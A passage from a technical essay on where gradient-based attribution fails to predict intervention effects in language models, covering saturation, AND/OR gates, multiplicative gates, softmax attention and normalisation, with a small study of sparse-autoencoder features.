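Both situations appear in the two papers usually cited for saturation, the loss of gradient where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered a single source, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They used this example to motivate a requirement named Sensitivity(a): if an input and its baseline differ in only one source and the outputs differ, that source must receive a nonzero score. Gradients violate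 this requirement, whereas ablating to the baseline satisfies it automatically. Shrikumar and colleagues considered two sources, with an output that stops responding once their sum passes 1. They noted that both gradients and single perturbations miss the effect at (1, 1). A more accurate derivative wouldn't solve this, because the problem comes from changing one source at a time.

This affects how to read any comparison of gradients with single ablations. Where each source can fully replace the other, as at (1, 1), the two scores agree because both miss the effect of removing the two sources together.

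Apollo Research's *attribution based parameter decomposition* introduced a way to split a network's weights into components. During training, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output, keeps only the highest-scoring components across a batch, and checks whether they reproduce the original output. In the discussion under the post, a reader doubted that gradients attribute accurately and asked whether the developers had compared them with the effects of disabling components. The developers replied that they had ablated components one by one in earlier versions, mostly on a small hand-coded model, and hadn't noticed much difference. They expected plain gradients to become inadequate on larger models or other architectures. Another participant had found the two kinds of score almost identical in language models. The reader replied that they were worried about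 particular cases, such as a saturated softmax, where the derivative vanishes and the method could ignore exactly what the network had learned to do reliably. The reported agreement is evidence against frequent errors of the (2, 0) kind, but it can't be evidence against the (1, 1) kind.

### AND and OR

Redundancy is the numerical version of a logical OR, in which either source is enough. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) behaves like an AND on inputs of 0 and 1, because the target is positive only when both sources are 1. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on noising and denoising, described in the background section, depends on the distinction between AND and OR.

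*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, where sources simply add. Noising suits AND gates, denoising suits OR gates, and either works for an ADDER. Gradient estimates follow the same pattern, but they find none of the inputs to an OR gate under noising and none of the inputs to an AND gate under denoising. A greedy search, which removes connections one after another without restoring them, finds some of these inputs. For example, once it has removed the first input of an OR gate, the second becomes necessary.

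The small functions show this. When both sources of the AND are 1, each has a gradient of 1, and removing either lowers the target by 1. When both are 0, the gradient is zero, and restoring only one source doesn't change the target.

But the gradient can also miss a source's effect on an AND gate under noising, depending on how the network builds the gate. The minimum of two non-negative numbers is another kind of AND, and two layers can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), an input that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, the minimum is 1, the ReLU neuron is off, and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the credit. Yet setting either source to zero lowers the target from 1 to 0, so x₂ is just as necessary, and ablating it alone is enough to show the effect that the gradient misses.

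Attribution methods disagree about how much credit x₂ should get. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients from (0, 0) also give everything to x₁, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the sources can be added, gives half to each. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to leave either source out. Theirs is the better case when the purpose is to list what the target depends on, because ablating either source removes the target entirely. But x₁ is the right answer if the purpose is to find the source that currently limits the target.

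Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. For gradient scores, this takes only one more backward pass. However, if the cutoffs keep different numbers of connections for noising and denoising, some ADDERs will be misclassified. Testing combinations of sources directly would be more certain, but a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs to test.

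Redundancy in real models is often partial, so a full OR gate is the extreme case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* that backup components make up for roughly 70% of a removed component's effect. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to show up in patching.

### Scores that add up without being causal

Some attribution methods promise that their scores add up to the output, a property known as completeness or conservation. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × activation has this property automatically. Multiplying every source by the same positive number k multiplies every pre-activation by k. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this leaves each neuron on the same side of its threshold, so the output is multiplied by k as well:

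f(kx) = k f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives g · x = f(x), where g is the gradient of f. The left side is the sum of the gradient × activation scores.

The proof also shows that the sum is exact for one intervention, shrinking all the sources to zero together, because that path never crosses a boundary. Setting a single source to zero moves the input in another direction and may switch neurons. The minimum function, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is again a good example because it has no biases. At (1, 3) the scores are 1 and 0, which add up to the target of 1, but the score for x₂ wrongly predicts that setting x₂ to zero would leave the output unchanged.

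Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backwards from layer to layer while keeping the total fixed. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient × activation when every activation function is piecewise linear. In such a network, LRP scores therefore fail in the same places as gradient × activation, even though LRP wasn't designed to estimate the effect of an intervention.

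Biases can also receive scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that a ReLU network's output equals the sum of the gradient × activation scores of its inputs and the corresponding scores of its biases. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this full-gradient method assigns 1 to the outer bias and 0 to x. They prefer it to methods that use a baseline, because those methods' scores change with the choice of baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues, however, consider large scores on biases potentially misleading.

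Shrikumar and colleagues' objection seems right when the goal is to explain an internal target on a particular prompt. The outer bias is 1 both at x = 0, where the output is 0, and at x = 2, so it can't explain why the output is higher at x = 2. The full gradient correctly records how the current value is computed, but it doesn't compare that value with any alternative.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map that scores only the sources can be both complete and constant throughout an activation region, as the gradient is, for every piecewise-linear function. A map is complete if the output can be recovered from the map and the input. An affine function of D sources has D weights and one constant, so D numbers cannot describe it. Requiring source scores to add up to the target therefore means either giving up a purely local description of the network or adding an entry for the constants.

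### Smooth gates

Many language models use a smooth function instead of ReLU. A common one is GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. There is no sharp boundary, and the slope changes gradually:

| Pre-activation z | GELU(z) | Slope | Slope × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | 3.036 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.083 |
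| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 | 0.036 |

GELU(0) is 0, so the second column is the actual change in output from z = 0, and the last column is the estimate. Far from zero, a GELU neuron behaves almost like a ReLU neuron without a bias. Near zero, the estimate is off by 29% at z = 1 and has the wrong sign at z = −1. So with GELU, gradient × activation attributions don't sum to the output even in a network with no bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret call the difference between the function's value and its slope times its input an implicit bias.

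The gradient can also miss a cause when the activation function is smooth. Patching a GELU neuron from z = −3 to z = 2 raises its activation by 1.96, but the slope at −3 predicts a change of −0.06. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of saturation at the upper end, where a smooth function rises by 0.993 between the baseline and the input but has a slope of only 0.034 at the input. Any method that uses only the slope at one point will make this error, whether or not the function has a kink. However, a smooth function has informative second derivatives, whereas those of a ReLU are zero everywhere except at the kink.

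### Gates that multiply

Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use the similar GeGLU. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, each SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights. They produce two numbers, x_gate and x_in, and the neuron's activation is

Swish(x_gate) · x_in

where Swish(z) is z times its sigmoid, a curve much like GELU. Swish is also known as SiLU.

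A product creates an error that has nothing to do with thresholds. Write p for the first factor and q for the second, with p = 3 and q = 2. The derivative with respect to p is q, because differentiation holds the other factor fixed. Likewise, the derivative with respect to q is p. Gradient × activation is therefore 3·2 = 6 for each factor, or 12 in total, although the product is 6. Setting either factor to zero does lower the product by 6, so each score is right for a single ablation. Only their sum is wrong for the removal of both. In general, if p changes by Δp and q by Δq, the product changes by

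q Δp + p Δq + Δp Δq

and the gradient omits the last term. If both factors start at zero, the last term is all there is. The gradient is then zero, and so is the effect of raising either factor alone, which makes the product another AND gate.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, derive the doubling for a whole gated MLP. They treat the sigmoid inside Swish as a constant, so the neuron's activation h is a constant times the product of two weighted sums of the input x. Multiplying x by k then multiplies h by k². For such a function, the argument that gave g · x = f(x) gives scores that sum to 2h instead of h. The excess compounds with depth, so a path through three gated MLPs would receive eight times its share.

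Their half rule divides the gradient by two at each product, which restores the correct sum. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves more generally that multiplying the gradient into one factor by a and the gradient into the other by b restores the sum whenever a + b = 1. The requirement that scores add up is therefore no reason to prefer an equal split.

Whether halving makes the score a better prediction of the effect of removing a source depends on whether that source supplies one factor or both. Suppose p = 3 comes entirely from one source and q = 2 from another. Removing either source lowers the product by 6, which the ordinary gradient predicts correctly, while the half rule predicts only 3. If one source supplies both factors, removing it still lowers the product by 6, but the ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the half rule is correct. Most sources in a real model contribute part of each factor,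 and in general neither rule is exact for them. The half rule is sensible for dividing up a neuron's activation, but it poorly predicts what happens when a researcher removes the source of a single factor.

### Thresholds in sparse features

When the target is a feature's pre-activation, the gradient does not depend on that feature's own threshold. Thresholds still matter when the path from source to target passes through other sparse features, for example when a researcher inserts a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into the model at a middle layer.

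A JumpReLU feature switches on and off more abruptly than a ReLU. It has a learned threshold θ, and its activation is z if z is above θ and 0 otherwise. With θ = 2, a pre-activation of 2.1 gives an activation of 2.1. If an intervention lowers the pre-activation by 0.2, the activation falls to 0. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.2, but the true drop is 2.1. With an ordinary ReLU, the error in a neuron's activation can never exceed the change in its pre-activation. With JumpReLU, even a tiny change can produce an error of about θ if it crosses the threshold.

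A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k features with the highest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Whether a feature is on therefore depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own, whereas a ReLU neuron's gate depends only on its own. Suppose k is 1 and two features have pre-activations of 3 and 2.5, so that only the first is active. A source feeds only the second feature, and an intervention on the source raises that feature's pre-activation by 1. The second feature turns on with an activation of 3.5, and the first falls from 3 to 0. The gradient predicts no change in either, because the second feature is off and the source has no connection to the first.

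It isn't clear how much error these thresholds add in practice. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which develops a second-order correction for attribution patching, identifies the ReLU or top-k step of a sparse autoencoder as another source of curvature but leaves measuring its size to future work. With a top-k step, each activation is exactly linear in its pre-activation as long as the same k features stay active. The error arises only when the set of active features changes, so curvature at the current point doesn't measure it.

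## Attention and normalisation in the backward pass

The toy transformer had constant attention weights and no normalisation step. In a real model, every attention weight depends on all the tokens the head can attend to, and the divisor in a normalisation step depends on the whole vector. Changing one source therefore rescales what the others contribute. A backward pass can differentiate through this rescaling or treat the weights and divisors as constants, and either choice gives some sources the wrong score.

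### Values and scores

At each position, an attention head forms a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every token it can read. After scaling, this dot product is the token's score, a_j for token j. The softmax turns the scores into weights:

s_j = exp(a_j) / the sum of exp(a_k) over all tokens k

The vectors that the head sums with these weights are the tokens' values.

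Let c_j be the amount by which the target rises per unit of weight on token j. If everything after the head is linear, the head contributes the sum of s_j c_j to the target. With the weights fixed, the gradient through the values is therefore exact. Queries and keys affect the target only through the softmax, where

∂t/∂a_j = s_j (c_j − c̄)

and c̄ is the average of all the c_k, weighted by attention. Raising a_j moves weight to token j from the other tokens, so the effect depends on how c_j compares with the average. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the same expression in a slightly different form.

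This derivative is close to zero when token j has almost no weight. It is also close to zero when token j has almost all the weight, because c̄ is then nearly equal to c_j. In both cases the softmax is saturated, but a large change in the score can still move most of the weight.

### A saturated weight

When only one score changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so the log-odds of the token's weight, log(s / (1 − s)), change by exactly as much as the score. A weight of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89. If the score falls by 8, the log-odds become −4.11 and the weight becomes 0.016, a drop of about 0.96. The initial slope is 0.98 · 0.02 = 0.0196, so the gradient gives a predicted drop of only 8 · 0.0196, or about 0.16.

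| Fall in the score | Predicted drop in the weight | True drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.507 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.964 |

Taking the gradient on the other run nearly removed the error for the ReLU neuron in the previous section, but it doesn't help here because the curve of weight against score is flat at both ends and steep in between. At a weight of 0.016 the slope is also 0.016, so the gradient predicts that restoring the score would raise the weight by only 0.13.

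The gradient can also overestimate an effect. At an attention weight of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so a fall of 8 in the score gives a predicted drop of 2 in the weight, but the weight can fall by at most 0.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that a small attention weight α becomes large once its score rises by about ln(1/α). A rise of that size brings the weight to just over one half, while a rise that falls short by 3 leaves it at about 5%. For α = 0.001, the required rise is 6.9. The gradient estimate of the resulting increase in weight is 0.007, but the actual increase is 0.499. A weight a thousand times smaller needs only a further 6.9. A tiny attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a token could not have mattered.

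### Recomputing the softmax

AtP*, the improved version of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, avoids the softmax derivative when the source is a query or a key. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Take the query from the other prompt and combine it with the current prompt's keys.
2. Compute the new attention weights s_j′ exactly.
3. Add up (s_j′ − s_j) c_j over all tokens, with c_j from the ordinary backward pass.

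Only the part of the network after the attention weights is linearised. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and c values of 10 and 0, and a patch lowers the first token's score by 8. The ordinary gradient predicts that the target falls by 1.6. Recomputing the weights gives a fall of 9.6, which is exact if the rest of the path is linear.

A key takes more work to correct than a query, because every later position may attend to it. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key changes only one score per query, so each query's weights on the other tokens all change by the same factor and can be rescaled instead of recomputed. With this shortcut, correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

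The correction fixes only the scores of queries and keys. If the source is an MLP neuron or a feature in an earlier layer, its gradient still passes through the ordinary softmax derivative of every attention head on the way to the target. Many maps of internal targets use such sources, so they keep the saturation error.

### Effects that cancel across paths

Kramár and colleagues found that the gradient also misses some large effects because a source's effects on the target through different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a source adds 10 to the target directly and subtracts 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, that estimate is off by 10%, but the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

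Their remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a five-layer model with the source in the first layer, blocking the layer responsible for the −9.9 gives an estimate of 10, blocking the source's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other three gives 0.1. The absolute values add up to 10.3. GradDrop divides this by 4 instead of 5, because the source's own layer always gives 0, so the score is 2.6.

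That score isn't a good estimate of the effect, and it has no sign. But it is 26 times the original estimate, so a researcher is much more likely to include the source among the candidates to patch.

### How many effects the gradient missed

Kramár and colleagues tested both corrections on Pythia open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured effects on the log probability of the correct next token. For one pair of prompts, about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, they ranked the largest model's attention components by their true patching effects and by their estimated effects.

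Many queries and keys with large true effects had low estimated ranks. Patching them often changed attention weights substantially, which is what saturation would produce. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these false negatives, and GradDrop made a smaller difference. For MLP neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses. Two of the three neurons that stood out had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, so cancellation is a convincing explanation for them. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

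These results concern only how the estimates rank candidates. The experiments did not measure how close the estimates came to the true effect sizes, or how common false positives were, because the recommended procedure is to patch the top candidates anyway. Someone who reads an attribution map without patching would not catch these errors. AtP* also did notably worse on indirect object identification under denoising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

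GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt. Neither correction rules out missed effects, so they added a check that patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and uses the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect.

### Tokens that carry the same content

The derivative s_j (c_j − c̄) is also zero when all the tokens that share the attention have the same c. Edin and colleagues give an example with three tokens, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first score moves weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores are lowered, because weight then moves to the third token. They call this compensation attention self-repair. It is the softmax version of the OR gate from the previous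 section.

Recomputing the softmax for one key at a time also gives zero, which is correct because patching that key alone has no effect. Recomputing it does help for a query, which affects all the scores at once and can clearly matter even when each key looks irrelevant on its own. Suppose the third token has a weight of 0.001 instead of 0, and a different query lowers the first two scores by 12 each. The head's output then falls by 0.99. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.012, while recomputing the softmax gives the right answer.

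### Holding the attention weights constant

A simpler option is to put a stop-gradient on the attention weights, so that the backward pass goes through the values only. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) recommends this because ordinary gradient × activation attributions do not sum to an attention head's contribution. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so scaling all the sources up by 1% raises the scores by about 2% and moves weight toward the tokens with the highest scores. The paper's result implies that the attributions sum to the head's contribution plus twice the covariance between the attention scores a_j and c_j, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. For two tokens with attention scores of 2 and 0 and c values of 10 and 0, the head contributes 8.8, but the attributions sum to 13.0.

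Holding the attention weights constant restores the sum, but it gives no credit to anything that acted through a query or a key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". With frozen attention, the explanation is that features on the earlier "Sally" token raised the output "Sally". This is true, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token rather than another. Attribution graphs froze attention in this way, and Kamath and colleagues say the omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

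How much the omission matters depends on the source and the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran interventions in six models of up to a billion parameters, both with attention free to change and with it frozen at its original pattern. When they replaced the whole state at one position with its value from a matched prompt, freezing preserved 90% of the effect on the answer, summed over 18,221 combinations of position, layer, task and model. When they instead patched single directions trained to change the answer, freezing removed 39% of the summed effect. Depending on the model, the median share removed was 57% to 72% on negative polarity and filler–gap tasks, and 16% to 26% on number agreement.

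The 90% figure is encouraging for freezing attention, although a sum over matched prompts can hide individual cases where the effect depends entirely on attention. The loss is probably smaller than 39% for directions that the model itself relies on. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that much of a trained direction's effect comes from the training objective, and freezing removed 58% of the part of that effect beyond what replacing the whole state achieved.

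### Expanding the score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' QK attribution method restores part of what frozen attention leaves out. An attention score, x_q · W_QK x_k, is a bilinear function of the residual streams at the query and key positions, meaning it is linear in each stream when the other is fixed. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The method writes each stream as a sum of sparse-autoencoder features, a bias and a reconstruction error, then multiplies out the product. If a normalisation step comes first, it must be replaced with a linear approximation before the expansion.

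Each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature then has its own term, and all the terms add up to the score. For example, suppose two features are active on each side and the bias and error are zero:

| | Key feature K1 | Key feature K2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature Q1 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Query feature Q2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The row and column totals are the gradient × activation scores of the four features, with the attention score as the target. K2 gets 0 because its two strong interactions cancel. If Q1 were inactive, K2 would supply all of the score. The four totals add up to 12, twice the actual score. The same double counting occurs with the two factors of a gated neuron.

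The method decides which heads to expand by splitting each connection between two features into the amounts that pass through individual heads. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to have this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of all the other heads were frozen. This suggests that other heads compensate when their attention patterns can change.

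Another test asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the color matched the fruit, and others responded when it didn't. Injecting a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". These tests are good evidence that the pairs had a causal role in the examples, but the examples are few and Kamath and colleagues describe them as first attempts.

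QK attribution explains a token's attention score, but the softmax makes the token's attention weight depend on the scores of competing tokens too. Suppose a feature pair contributes 3 to a token's score. If the token's log-odds are 10, removing the pair lowers the token's weight from 0.99995 to 0.9991. If they are 3, the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues list competition between tokens as the method's main gap. The method can expand every token's score, but finding the features that kept attention away from the other tokens still takes manual inspection.

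Other methods use small subspaces instead of pairs of autoencoder features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable low-rank components, including some for a word's category.

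### Differentiating a normalisation step

Normalisation raises the same choice between differentiating and freezing. Leaving out the learned scale and a constant factor, RMSNorm divides the stream h by its length |h|. Let n = h/|h|, and let the target be t = d · n, as it would be for a neuron or feature that reads the normalised stream. The quotient rule needs the gradient of |h|, which is n, and gives

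g = d/|h| − (d · h) n/|h|² = (d − t n)/|h|

Subtracting t n removes exactly the component of d that is parallel to h. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the stream:

g · h = (d · h)/|h| − t (n · h)/|h| = t − t = 0

This is expected, because doubling h leaves n unchanged. But it means that the gradient × activation scores of the whole stream add up to zero, however active the feature is, so positive scores for some parts must be offset by negative scores for others.

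LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and the Jacobian given in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) removes a second component, the one along the vector of all ones. In practice the scores don't sum to exactly zero, because the code adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of the total that remains is ε / (ε + variance), which is tiny when the variance is much larger than ε. In transformer layers like those in the background section, the stream also bypasses the normalisation, so the scores for a later target need not cancel completely.

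Let the stream be a two-number vector h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the target be the first normalised coordinate, 3/5 = 0.6. The target's gradient with respect to h is (0.2, 0) if the denominator is frozen at 5, and (0.128, −0.096) if we differentiate through it.

| Part of the stream | Score, denominator frozen | Score, denominator differentiated | Contribution by zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
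| First entry, 3 | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| Second entry, 4 | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

Removing the first entry leaves (0, 4), and the target falls from 0.6 to 0. The frozen score is right here because the denominator doesn't matter when the numerator is zero. Removing the second entry leaves (3, 0), and the target rises to 1. The second entry affects the target only by increasing the denominator. The frozen score misses this effect, but differentiating through the denominator captures most of it.

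The close match between −0.384 and −0.4 is partly luck. Suppose a part of the stream is perpendicular to the rest, contributes nothing to the numerator and makes up a tenth of the stream's squared length. Removing it raises the target by 5.4%. Differentiating through the normalisation predicts 10% and freezing the normalisation predicts 0, so their errors are about equal. The derivative overshoots because removing the part reduces the stream's squared length by the part's own squared length, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives twice that reduction.

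### When to freeze the denominator

If the whole stream is replaced at once by one of the same length, freezing the denominator predicts the change in the target exactly. For example, replacing (3, 4) with (−4, 3) changes the target by −1.4, as freezing predicts, while differentiating through the denominator predicts −0.8. Differentiating is exact when the replacement is longer but points in the same direction. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) leaves the target unchanged, but freezing predicts a rise of 0.6.

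Nanda recommended freezing for patches of the whole stream because streams from two prompts usually have similar lengths but may point in very different directions. The geometric analysis by Kramár and colleagues largely supports this. Freezing gives the smaller error when the angle between the two streams exceeds 60 degrees, except in some unusual cases where the replacement stream is much longer. It often gives the larger error when the streams are close, as they are after a patch to a single neuron or head. They did not test these results on a real model.

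Edin and colleagues prefer freezing the normalisation scale in general. They regard the rescaling as another form of self-repair, in which the remaining components grow when one is removed, and argue that ordinary gradients underestimate components for this reason. The first entry of (3, 4), for example, gets 0.384 instead of 0.6. But the rescaling is also a real consequence of the ablation, and it is the only way the second entry affects the feature. Freezing is the better choice for dividing up the feature's present value, since the scores then add up to it, but a poor choice for finding components that suppress a feature by making the stream longer.

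Some models also normalise queries and keys before taking their dot product, so the choice of whether to freeze the denominator arises inside the attention score too. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) studies this choice for the gradients that train the projection weights. Freezing the denominator introduces a component along the weights, which the standard gradient lacks. Similarly, an attribution map with frozen denominators assigns credit to a key's length, even though normalisation removes that length before the head computes its score.

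## Tests with an internal feature as the target

A map can be inaccurate at a gate, a softmax or a normalisation step, but only experiments can show how much these errors matter for a feature in a trained model. Most of the relevant experiments use the model's output as the target. The most direct evidence on internal features comes from a two-week research sprint in early 2024, in which a small team applied MLP linearisation to sparse-autoencoder features.

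### Five features in two small models

The team used two toy language models, one with a single layer and one with two. Both have a 512-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 GELU neurons per MLP. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features. The team took a feature's score before its ReLU as the target and computed its gradient back through the MLP to the residual stream.

Four of the five features came from the one-layer model:

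- The bracket feature is active on the token (' in code.
- The "it is" feature is active on "is" after "it".
- The 't feature is active on the end of words like "doesn't".
- The theology feature is active on "is" in texts about religion or politics.

The fifth is the dictionary feature, from the two-layer model. It is active on the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before John in {'name': 'John'}.

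The team picked these features mostly because they looked interesting, but never dropped one after starting to study it, so the results include the features for which the method worked badly.

Five features are too few to estimate how often linearisation fails. If it failed for one feature in a random sample of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%, and these five weren't chosen at random. They can still show that a certain kind of failure or success is possible, and suggest which conditions matter.

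### A gradient from one prompt, tried on others

The first test used steering, or adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. The team took the gradient for the 't feature on a prompt that strongly activated it. They added this gradient to the stream before the MLP on five other prompts, each made up of "The quick brown fox" and one more word. They also computed the gradient on each of these prompts and measured its cosine similarity with the gradient on "The quick brown fox doesn't". A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

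| Last word | Score before | Score after | Increase | Cosine, LayerNorm frozen | Cosine, LayerNorm differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The vector raised the score on every prompt, so its direction was useful even on prompts where the feature had been far from active. If everything between the stream and the score were linear, the increase would be the same each time, but it was more than twice as large on "dont" as on "testing". The gradients also became more like the one on "doesn't" as the feature's score rose.

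The team saw the same pattern on a larger set of prompts for the dictionary feature. They took 48 examples spread evenly over the range of its score and compared their gradients in pairs using cosine similarity. The mean cosine was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. Agreement rose abruptly at about the score where the feature starts to fire. The feature's own ReLU can't explain this rise, because the team computed the gradients without it.

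If 24 gradients have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.70, each has a cosine of about 0.85 with their average. If the pairwise cosine is 0.31, each has a cosine of about 0.58 with the average. An average over strongly activating prompts is therefore a fair summary of the individual gradients, but an average over weakly activating prompts describes none of them well.

The third test also used the dictionary feature as the target. For each feature of the first layer's autoencoder, the team computed its virtual weight to the target, then added its decoder vector to the residual stream before the second MLP and measured how the target's score changed. On the prompt `{'name': '`, where the dictionary feature is highly active, the measured changes closely followed the virtual weights. On `{'name': testing testing`, where it is inactive, the changes were smaller and the virtual weights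 did not predict them.

The team hypothesized that prompts which strongly activate a feature lie close together in activation space, in a region where the MLP behaves similarly throughout. Such prompts would turn on mostly the same MLP neurons.

That explanation fits, but steering and the cosines both test whether a gradient carries over to another prompt. The injection test may do the same, since the team seems to have used the same virtual weights for both prompts. An attribution map uses the gradient of its own prompt, which could be accurate for moderate changes even if it is very different from the gradients on other prompts.

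### Component scores against zero ablation

The team tested the maps more closely by comparing their scores with the effects of interventions. For each feature, they took the 200 prompts that activated it most and another 200 spread evenly over its activation range. On each prompt, they zero-ablated whole components, such as the token embedding or the output of the attention layer, and checked how well the change in the feature's activation correlated with the component's score. They ran everything twice, once with LayerNorm frozen and once differentiating through it.

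| Feature | Agreement with zero ablation | Effect of freezing LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | Strong, even on the evenly spread prompts | Little difference |
| "it is" | High with LayerNorm differentiated | No agreement left |
| 't | Good with LayerNorm differentiated | Noticeably worse, especially on the evenly spread prompts |
| Theology | Weaker, but still decent | Noticeably better on the evenly spread prompts |
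| Dictionary | Decent on the top 200, very poor on the evenly spread prompts | Somewhat better on the top 200 |

Agreement was generally better on the most strongly activating prompts, though scores held up across the whole activation range for the bracket feature but not for the dictionary feature. The evenly spread prompts also all activated the feature to some degree, so the comparison doesn't cover prompts on which a feature is off. The injection test gives some reason to distrust maps for such prompts, but the team did not check those maps against ablation.

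A correlation is also a lenient standard. If every score were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect.

In the one-layer model, a feature depends on the stream only through the normalised vector. So if the gradient includes LayerNorm, the scores of all the parts of the stream sum to almost zero, as the previous section showed, but the effects of zero ablation need not. The agreement for the "it is" and 't features therefore means that the scores were correlated with the effects, but the scores may still have been the wrong size.

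### The conflict over LayerNorm

The team recommended freezing LayerNorm where possible. Their main evidence was that gradients computed with LayerNorm frozen had much higher cosine similarity across prompts. Differentiating through LayerNorm removes the part of the gradient that lies along the residual stream. In a small model, a single token's embedding can make up much of the stream, so this can remove a large part of the feature's direction.

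The ablation results don't support a general rule. Freezing did better for two features, worse for two, and about the same for the fifth. Consistency across prompts is also weak evidence of accuracy. Differentiation removes the component that points along the stream, and this component changes with the prompt. Keeping it makes gradients more alike, whether or not they predict interventions better.

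The two standards disagreed on the "it is" feature. When the team left LayerNorm out of the derivative, the gradient gave a readable token list but lost all agreement with zero ablation. Ranking the vocabulary by de-embedding put "is" first and "are" second, and "are" was also a reasonable prediction because the feature fires slightly on ". It are". When the team differentiated LayerNorm, most of the top tokens made no sense, although "Is" was second.

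Part of this may arise because the two methods consider different changes to the stream. De-embedding compares tokens that could replace the current one, and a replacement need not change the stream's length much. Zero ablation of the embedding removes a large part of the stream and can change its length substantially. By the geometry in the previous section, freezing suits the first kind of change, and the derivative of the denominator matters more for the second. But this can't be the whole explanation, because freezing improved the agreement with zero ablation for the theology and dictionary features.

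### An attention layer that the map left out

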